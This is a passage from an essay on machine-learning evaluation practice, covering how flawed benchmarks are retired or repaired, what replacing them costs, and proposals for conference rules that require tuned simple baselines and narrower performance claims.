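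Under the proposal, whoever retires a benchmark publishes a report with the reasons, evidence, timetable, any alternatives and advice on interpreting old results. San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate this with a partly fictional report from May 2025 that retires part of the original SWE-bench because of its real faults. The report directs users to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned nine months later. Whoever retires a benchmark should therefore also report how thoroughly any alternative has been checked.

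A benchmark's developers know it best, but they may want to protect their reputation or may have stopped maintaining the benchmark. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore also let government agencies and industry panels retire benchmarks. Developers could appeal, and independent experts would help review the decision. In the European Union, for example, the AI Office could keep a list of retired safety tests and require companies to update their documents when it adds a test.

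OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, but on Pro it was a competitor with no authority over the benchmark, so it could only withdraw its own recommendation. San Joaquin and colleagues note that companies have little reason to give up a benchmark on which their models look good. A company that has fallen behind has an incentive to drop it. The decision on Pro would have been easier to trust if an independent panel had had access to the verdict on each task.

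None of these retirements began with a simple baseline. The nearest criterion is statistical bias, which San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate with a model that does well at finding anomalies by calling everything normal. That model is a trivial predictor, not a tuned simple method that matches an elaborate one, so the advice to retire graph datasets that fixed features can solve would need another criterion. TruthfulQA is closer to a retirement prompted by a baseline, because its developers released a new version after Turner's rules had found answers without using the questions.

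### Repairing a benchmark instead

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had faults on a similar scale but was corrected rather than retired. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the flags. A month later Epoch AI released a second version, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. The first version is still available.

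This was more useful than OpenAI's response to Pro, because researchers can score a model on both versions and see how much the corrections changed its score. It probably also helped that each problem has one definite answer, which is easier to correct than software tests that must accept every valid program. But only 12 of the problems are public, so outsiders can't check most of the repairs. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

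The Humanity's Last Exam benchmark has changed more than once. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced it with 3,000 questions. According to Scale AI, the developers then removed questions that a model could easily answer with a web search and replaced some of them from a reserve, which left 2,500. The latest version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) calls it "refined" and now uses it in place of the full exam, but does not explain what was wrong with the other 1,500.

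The new balance of questions affects scores by itself. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50% on knowledge. Each category makes up half the questions, so the totals are 68% and 64%. If reasoning made up 70% of the questions, the totals would be 72% and 69.6%, and the gap would shrink from 4 points to 2.4 without either model improving.

MMLU, the collection of exam questions, is still in use long after researchers documented its errors. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a 2024 study that estimated that 6.49% of its questions had errors, including 57% of those it analysed in virology. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that two researchers in Colorado found more in December 2026. They ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and found that the official answer was wrong for 63 of 69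 disputed ones. Like the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, this proportion describes only the suspicious questions, and the 63 errors are 1.2% of all the questions they ran.

How much these errors matter depends on which models a researcher compares. They can easily reverse the order of two models that score 92% and 93%, but they matter much less for two small models that score 45% and 60%. It would be reasonable to retire MMLU for leading models and keep it for small ones. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend separate lists of retired benchmarks for different uses.

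Companies also keep reporting scores they know are doubtful. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's score on Pro with an asterisk and a warning about memorization when it launched the model in April 2026. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote for several versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra wants companies to publish a second score on the cleaner part of a benchmark, which would give readers more information than a footnote.

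### The costs of replacement

Replacing a benchmark breaks the record of progress. The coding company Cognition tested the same models on two versions of its own benchmark, which grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter grading than version 1.1:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
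| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Comparing a future model's 45% on version 2.0 with SWE-2's 50% on version 1.1 would wrongly suggest that the older model was better. Subtracting a fixed number of points would not make the versions comparable, because models' scores dropped by 9 to 26 points. Version 2.0 separates these models better, with a gap of 21.6 points between first and last instead of 7.6. SWE-2 also falls from third place to last, which could mean that version 1.1 overstated its ability or that the two versions measure different skills.

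Combined indexes have the same problem. Artificial Analysis (2026) held back changes to its Intelligence Index during several major model launches so that scores would stay comparable. In September it removed GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, because the benchmark was saturated. The larger update in October widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model from 3 points to 12. Much of that change could come from the new tests, so the two numbers alone don't show that open models suddenly fell behind. Artificial Analysis also launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale.

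Smaller revisions can be less disruptive. When Artificial Analysis updated its knowledge test AA-Omniscience, it removed saturated and public questions, revised ambiguous or faulty ones and added new ones, but scores fell by an average of only 2 points. Such a comparison requires testing the same models on both versions, which is worth doing while the old version is still available.

An easy benchmark can also serve as a regression test, a check that a new model can still do what older ones could. CritPt v2, for example, has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of them in its index, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the 40 hard questions. If it also solves the other 30, its score on the full set is 84%. The 30 easy questions don't help rank the leading models, but the score on the hard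 questions wouldn't show whether a later model had begun to fail the easy ones. Running the easy questions occasionally, outside the index, could catch this at little expense.

The worst outcome is a successor with more serious faults than the benchmark it replaces, as probably happened with Pro. A harder benchmark gives lower scores at first, so low scores can look like a sign of quality even when broken tests cause them. Auditing a random sample of the new tasks before recommending them would have taken much less work than the reviews OpenAI later carried out.

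Developers are now turning to private tests because they fear leaks. Private test sets or held-out answers account for 60% of the latest Intelligence Index. Some companies go further and report results on benchmarks that nobody else can use. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", for which OpenAI reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for its predecessor but gave no information about the tasks or how anyone had checked them. Outsiders cannot audit such a benchmark as they did Pro, whose faults they exposed in February, months before OpenAI confirmed them.

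## Reporting rules and the arguments over making baselines compulsory

Retirement deals with a faulty benchmark after researchers have relied on it, while a rule about baselines would apply when a paper first comes out. In 2026 neither NeurIPS nor ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, had a general rule requiring authors to report a tuned simple baseline.

### Rules for papers that introduce a method

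Every submission to NeurIPS (2026) must include a checklist of 16 questions. None of them is about whether the paper includes a strong baseline. Baselines come up only in the guidance on sharing code, which tells authors to provide scripts for "the new proposed method and baselines". NeurIPS does ask how authors chose their hyperparameters, but those who searched 200 settings for their own method and ran a baseline on default settings can comply by reporting exactly that. Authors can also answer "No" to most questions if they give a reason. For example, NeurIPS lets them leave out error bars that would take too much computing power to produce.

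NeurIPS's 2026 reviewing guidelines come closer to a baseline rule, but only for papers about a practical application. Authors who present a new method in such a paper should compare it with baseline machine-learning methods and any common approach that doesn't use machine learning. This rule would not have prevented the weak comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim found in papers on solving equations. Those papers all included a standard method, but most of the comparisons were unfair.

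ICML (2026) asks reviewers whether the experiments are well designed and support the claims, but its review form has no item on baselines. ICML's 2024 guidelines for authors covered hyperparameters, error bars and computing power, but not baselines. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, has asked for more detail about tuning. Its *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) includes the exact number of training runs, the bounds for each hyperparameter and the method of choosing between settings. If authors gave these details for every method in a paper, readers could at least see when one method had received much more tuning than another.

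Most of these rules are about reproducibility, which *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2022) describes as getting similar results with the same code and data. A weak baseline can still be reproducible, since anyone who reruns it with the same poor settings will get the same low score.

Reviewers often demand baselines even when no rule requires them. *ICML Posters and Scope*, an older blog post about what the conference accepts, already called comparison with existing baselines important for papers on new algorithms. Hal Daumé, who studies language processing, wrote in 2014 that reviewers had complained about the baselines in nearly every paper Daumé had submitted. Authors who first learn of such a demand from a review have little time to meet it, since NeurIPS (2026), for example, allowed five days for replies, from 22 to 27 July. With a written rule, authors would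 at least know about the requirement before they ran their experiments.

### Rules for papers that introduce a benchmark

NeurIPS has a separate track for benchmarks, datasets and studies of evaluation. Under the track's 2026 call for papers, submissions need not introduce a new model or outperform earlier work. NeurIPS asks reviewers of benchmark papers to consider saturation and overfitting, but tells them that "Beating a baseline is not required". The compulsory checks cover anonymity, code and the documentation of new data.

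A benchmark paper may not contain a new method, so it makes sense that it need not beat a baseline. But designers could still report a simple baseline's score to test the benchmark itself. NeurIPS already has a similar requirement for training datasets. Under its 2026 FAQ, submitters must demonstrate that the data improves results, and a dataset with only the "potential" to do so is out of scope. Benchmark designers could likewise have to show that a simple method leaves room for improvement.

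NeurIPS asks for more from people who organise competitions. Reviewers of competition proposals consider the question "Are baselines available and credible?"

Two independent checklists for benchmark designers include trivial baselines. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 good practices and scores 24 benchmarks on them. Its design practices include reporting the score from random guessing, human performance, and the metric's lowest and highest values, but not the score of a tuned simple method. Zhu and colleagues (2025) ask designers in their checklist to report the results of trivial agents. They found that an agent could pass 38% of a set of airline tasks by doing nothing.

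Both checklists would have helped with problems like Finley's tornado forecasts, where a constant answer scored higher. They would not have revealed that averaging the neighbours in advance could beat every network in GraphBench's original results on the Bluesky task, because that required a method that learns from the data.

### Whether a rule would change what researchers do

Neither NeurIPS nor ICML has had a general baseline rule, so there is no direct evidence of what one would do. Rules about error bars offer an indirect comparison. NeurIPS introduced its checklist, which asks about error bars, in 2021, and ICML based its own guidelines on it. Yet only 16% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' survey, which ran up to 2024, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Reuel and colleagues found that most of the 24 benchmarks they assessed did not report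 statistical significance. This suggests that a checklist question has a limited effect when authors can answer "No". The evidence is weak because both studies include benchmarks from other conferences or from before 2021, and neither compares papers published before and after a rule took effect.

Oh finds encouragement in two medical standards that address a similar problem. CONSORT is a checklist of what researchers must disclose about a clinical trial, and GRADE separates the quality of evidence from the strength of a recommendation. Oh credits both with improving medical practice without requiring new experiments, but gives no figures for the improvement. A baseline rule would often require new experiments, so researchers might resist it more.

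A conference could measure the effect of a baseline rule by randomly sampling papers from the years before and after the rule was introduced. Experts who didn't know the year of each paper could then retune the baselines. Counting how many papers mention a baseline would take less work but be less useful, since authors can satisfy a rule by reporting a weak one.

### Fields with a customary baseline

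In some fields researchers expect a particular baseline even without a formal rule. Meteorologists calculate a forecast's skill relative to a reference forecast, so the baseline is part of the measure. This makes a baseline hard to omit but does not ensure that it is strong. Finley's forecasts, for example, had positive skill against random guessing but negative skill against the constant forecast.

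In document retrieval, the task is to find the documents that best match a query. The customary baseline is BM25, which matches words and does not need a neural network. For each word in the query, it gives a document the following credit, then adds up the credits:

credit = *w* × *f*(*k* + 1) / [*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*)]

Here *w* is a weight that is higher for rarer words, *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and *L* is the document's length divided by the average document length. The settings *k* and *b* are often 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, one occurrence in a document of average length scores *w*, two score 1.38*w* and ten score 1.96*w*, so each repetition adds less than the one before. In a document of twice the average length, one occurrence scores only 0.71*w*. BM25 takes little work to tune because it has only two settings, and researchers broadly agree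 on what it is.

Even so, reporting a baseline by custom does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Running Fast Standing Still*, a news summary, describes a meta-analysis that found researchers had compared recent retrieval models with weak baselines. The newer models did not outscore a model from 2009 on Robust04, a standard retrieval test.

### Four positions

People who want better baselines could support any of four policies:

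| Policy | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory baselines with consequences for datasets | Authors report a tuned simple baseline, and the field reconsiders datasets on which it matches the best methods | A tie may come from a badly trained rival instead of an easy dataset |
| Compulsory disclosure | Authors report the baseline, but their method does not have to win | Reviewers may reject a method that loses |
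| Baselines maintained by the benchmark's owners | The owners tune a baseline and publish its score for everyone to use | The score goes out of date if they stop working on it |
| Recommendation only | Authors decide which baselines to run | Authors gain little from making a rival stronger |

Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz support the first policy for their part of graph learning, though they would retire datasets only where appropriate. That policy combines two decisions. One tuned run is enough to justify reporting the baseline's score, but retiring the dataset also requires evidence that better training would not break the tie.

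SWE-bench's separate leaderboard, on which every language model runs in the same minimal program, is an example of the third policy. The owners do the work once, and authors can't weaken the baseline to make their own method look better. But owners can also get baselines wrong, and Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz describe those published by GraphBench as untuned. If owners accepted better settings from outsiders, every later paper could use the improved baselines. This would help with the outdated scores that are common in graph-learning papers.

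The evidence best supports compulsory disclosure for papers that claim a new method is better. Disclosure would take less work if benchmark owners supplied baselines. Several objections affect how strict the rule should be.

### Cost to small groups

A group with little computing power may struggle to tune a second method. The extra computing time depends on how the rule defines equal tuning. If a regression trains in a minute and a network in an hour, giving both the same number of trials adds less than 2% to the time needed to tune the network alone. Giving both the same computing time would double the total, though probably with little benefit after the regression's first few hundred settings.

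The objection is much stronger if the baseline also takes a lot of computing power, as training a language model with AdamW does. A conference could then accept a smaller experiment or a score from a careful earlier study. NeurIPS already asks whether a competition's rules help groups with fewer resources, for example by limiting computing power or model size.

Small groups may also benefit from the rule. They have enough compute to run simple baselines, and if a paper reported that one of these tied with a method that needs far more compute, they would know they don't need that method. Without the rule, each group has to find this out for itself.

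### No agreed meaning of "strong"

A baseline's strength depends on how researchers run it as well as on which method they choose. *Running Fast Standing Still* notes that the LSTM, a type of neural network from 1997, scored higher than newer models on tests of language modelling once researchers tuned its hyperparameters. A 2018 study found that the original generative adversarial network, a program that learns to produce realistic images, did as well as later versions when researchers used more computing power for its hyperparameter search. A rule that only required an "LSTM" baseline would have allowed either a poorly tuned or a well-tuned one.

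A rule can specify a procedure instead of defining "strong". Each field could name one or two baseline methods, specify how many settings to try, and require the baselines and the models compared with them to use the same inputs and data splits. A named method may be a poor choice for a particular dataset, but readers would know how the baseline was produced and could compare papers.

The procedure includes giving every method the same information. Daumé recalled a 2005 talk at which Regina Barzilay, another language researcher, asked whether any of the baselines had the same information as the new method. None did, so the improvement could have come from the extra data instead of the new technique. The published paper added a baseline with the same information. Lafrance avoids this problem by using the same fixed features for every classifier.

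### Good ideas that do not yet win

A strong baseline might lead reviewers to reject a method that would have improved with more work. Dehghani and colleagues warn that the choice of tasks, together with pressure from the research community, can unfairly hold back whole classes of models.

There is a historical reason for concern. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, on which the most advanced AI systems could not beat statistical approaches that people called "dumb". The magazine says this helped bring about an "AI winter", a long period of reduced interest and funding. But the harm came from cutting support for the whole field, and the comparison itself was useful because statistical methods later became standard in speech recognition.

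Strong baselines also did not stop progress in a more recent case, tabular data, where pretrained models overtook tuned tree models on some small datasets. Neither case shows how many good ideas researchers abandoned.

A disclosure rule could reduce the risk by stating that reviewers should not reject a paper just for losing to the baseline. NeurIPS already has categories for papers with other aims. Under its reviewing guidelines, a theoretical paper needs no experiments, and a "Concept and Feasibility" paper may present an idea too large to test fully in one paper if it is highly novel and its claims are strongly supported. NeurIPS also instructs reviewers not to penalise authors for being honest about limitations, and it could extend that instruction to cover losses to a baseline.

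Reviewers might still prefer papers whose methods score highest. But if a method costs 60 times as much as a regression and scores lower, readers need to know, and the paper should explain what else the method offers.

### Who tunes the rival

Authors usually hope the baseline will lose. In *Use Proper Baselines!*, Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, describes a doctoral student whose new algorithm was slightly better than the baseline in one experiment, where the baseline was somebody else's published result. The algorithm was hugely better in all the other experiments, where the student had written the baselines and had carefully tuned the new algorithm but none of the baselines. Some of those baselines scored barely higher than a rule that always picks the most common answer.

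Reiter points out that reviewers find it hard to judge how well an author tuned a baseline, and suggests having someone else implement, tune and test it. For an entirely new task, the author can present the task as the main contribution and the algorithm as a first baseline for others to beat.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) defines competitions as contests in which independent teams attempt the same task in parallel within a fixed period. Entrants tune their own methods and want to win, so anyone who enters a simple method has a strong incentive to tune it well. However, a competition covers only the tasks its organisers choose, so it cannot check the comparisons in most papers.

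Another option is to check papers after publication. NeurIPS (2026) invites studies that retest published claims, if the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has already accepted the study. People who retest someone else's method have less reason to favour it, though they may hope to find a dramatic failure. But other researchers may build on a result before anyone retests it, and many papers will never be retested.

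### Gains that do not carry over

Daumé objected to the assumption, common among reviewers who ask for strong baselines, that a method that improves a strong system will also improve a weaker one, perhaps by more. He called it false in many cases and gave an example from machine translation. A new neural-network component had improved one team's strong system by several points on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations. Many other teams then tried it, but Daumé had heard of gains of only one or two points.

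Systems can reach similar scores with different weaknesses. Suppose two translation programs both score 30, but one makes most of its mistakes in word order and the other in vocabulary. A component that fixes word order will help the first much more than the second. Strength is therefore not a single scale, and beating one system does not imply beating every weaker one.

This is a good argument against treating one comparison as proof of a general improvement, but a weaker one against requiring the comparison. Daumé did not want researchers to return to very weak baselines, because there are so many ways to beat them that readers learn little from a win. He judged experiments by what readers learn from them. If authors claim that a component fixes word order, they should test it on several systems and show that it makes word-order mistakes less common.

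### The case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, whom Quanta interviewed, partly defends benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because they worked despite breaking statistical advice to keep test data locked away. His 2025 book of the same title lists critics' complaints, including that researchers overfit to benchmarks and build models that exploit flaws in the data. The essay accepts these complaints but argues that benchmarks have produced reliable rankings of models. A model's accuracy often changes a great deal from one dataset to another, but the order of the models changes much less.

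*ImageNot* (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible, using noisy web data. When the main networks of the ImageNet era were trained on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The size of each network's relative improvement also carried over, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

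The ranking of complete networks can stay the same on new data, as in ImageNot, even if the gain from adding one component varies between systems, as in the translation example. The ImageNot result therefore does not necessarily contradict Daumé.

Hardt's essay does not discuss compulsory baselines, but its evidence is relevant to them. Hardt argues against retiring a dataset simply because it looks easy. CIFAR-10 has tiny images in only ten classes, yet its rankings largely agree with ImageNet's, and researchers used it for years to find promising designs with little compute. However, a ranking includes only methods that somebody has tested, so if nobody enters a simple method, comparing elaborate ones will not show that it could have won.

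Rankings are also less stable on benchmarks that combine many tasks. Hardt notes that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the leaders. A reporting rule could have this effect if it brought many simple baselines onto a leaderboard. Suppose a leaderboard uses the average rank over three tasks, and model A beats model B on the first two but loses on the third. A leads with an average of (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33, against (2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.67 for B. Two simple baselines are then added, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B's average is still 1.67. B takes the lead although neither model's answers have changed. A leaderboard can avoid this by displaying the baselines but leaving them out when it calculates the ranks.

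### Narrower claims instead of more experiments

Oh would prefer to change the language of papers, since more than 30% of papers at many major conferences claim the state of the art in their abstracts. Readers may take this to mean that a method wins by a meaningful amount, on most tasks and regardless of which datasets the researchers chose. Oh tests these three assumptions as follows:

1. The average lead, divided by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks, should be more than 0.2.
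2. The leader should win on more than 60% of tasks.
3. Reversing the result should require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

Suppose one model beats another by 10 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of four others. Its average lead is 1.2 points, which passes the first test with a value of 0.24. But it fails the other two tests, because it wins on only one of the five tasks (20%) and removing that task would reverse the result. A paper could accurately say that this model has the higher average score, but saying that it "outperforms" the other would mislead most readers.

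Oh applied the tests to pairs of leading models on ten leaderboards. About 52% of the 1,702 pairs failed at least one test, with rates from 39% to 75% on individual leaderboards. Five of the ten leaderboards come from two benchmarks, TabArena and a collection of forecasting tasks, and those five have the highest failure rates. On the other five, the overall rate is 45%. Using more tasks did not always lower the failure rate, which was about the same on MMLU with 7 subjects as with 57.

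These tests take almost no work, and conferences could adopt them immediately. But they cover only the methods already in the table, so more careful wording cannot replace running the missing baseline. A network that beats every other network by a similar margin on every task will pass all three tests, even if a logistic regression that nobody ran would have beaten it.

Oh also asks reviewers to reconsider routine demands to "add more baselines", which can push authors to chase leaderboard positions instead of explaining their contribution. A rule that named one or two baselines could also help with this, because authors who had run them properly would have a good reason to refuse requests for more.

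### Automatic baselines in peer review

Ellington and colleagues suggest that reviewers could use baselines written by a language model. Authors would then no longer tune the baselines, and running them would take little computing. Five half-hour programs on four processors use at most 10 processor-hours per task. For 10,000 submissions with one task each, that is 100,000 processor-hours, or about four days on a cluster with 1,000 processors, plus the cost of the language model. Somebody would also have to prepare the data and instructions for each task, which may cost more.

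Current rules are an obstacle, because reviewers in the NeurIPS track for benchmarks and evaluations may not use language models or AI agents at all, partly to keep submissions confidential. The main NeurIPS track was testing approved language-model support in 2026, and ICML assigns each reviewer a policy on using language models. Authors could avoid the problem by running a standard tool before submission and including its program and score. The organisers could also run the tool in a closed environment.

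An automatic score should not decide whether a paper is accepted. Missing instructions seem to have made one of Ellington and colleagues' baselines look very weak, while unmatched data splits could have made others look too strong. A high score would be a good reason to ask the authors for a proper comparison, but a low score would not prove that their own baselines were adequate.

### What a workable rule would specify

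The right baseline depends on what a paper claims. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) arranges claims on a ladder of five steps, each requiring new evidence, and notes that a leaderboard normally supports at most the first two. For each step, the second column below adds a comparison that a baseline rule could require.

| Claim | Comparison required |
|---|---|
| The method gets a stated score | A trivial predictor |
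| The method beats named rivals | Those rivals and a tuned simple baseline, under matched conditions |
| The gain comes from the new idea | The same method without the new idea, tuned again |
| The gain holds elsewhere | The same comparisons on other datasets |
| The method makes progress on the real task | Whatever people now use for the task, with or without machine learning |

To report the tuning budget, authors would state the number of settings, the range of each and the total computing time for every method they ran. The simple baseline would get at least as many trials as the new method. A checklist hosted by McGill University already includes the range of hyperparameters and how the best ones were selected, so the main change would be to require both for competing methods too.

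Authors would report the gap between the two methods with a 95% confidence interval, using a paired comparison if both methods were tested on the same items. Anyone claiming a tie would also have to state the largest difference they consider unimportant. A complete disclosure could be as short as this: "Logistic regression on the same features scored 88.9% (200 settings, 3 hours). Our network scored 90.1% (30 settings, 30 hours). The gap is 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 2.1."

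Papers that introduce a benchmark need a different version of the rule. Benchmark designers would report results for a trivial predictor, a baseline that isn't given the information the task should require and, where training data exists, a tuned simple method. The paper could be published even if one of these baselines did well, since a benchmark that a simple method can solve may still distinguish between other methods. But the designers would have to explain what the benchmark can still measure.

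Grounds for exemption should be few and public. Theoretical papers and papers that don't claim better performance would be exempt. Authors could also cite an existing baseline score if it came from the same data split and a documented search. If a comparison would require too many resources, they could run it on a smaller version of the problem and limit their claim to that scale. For tasks without labelled training data, as in many tests of language models, a smaller language model could replace a trained classifier.
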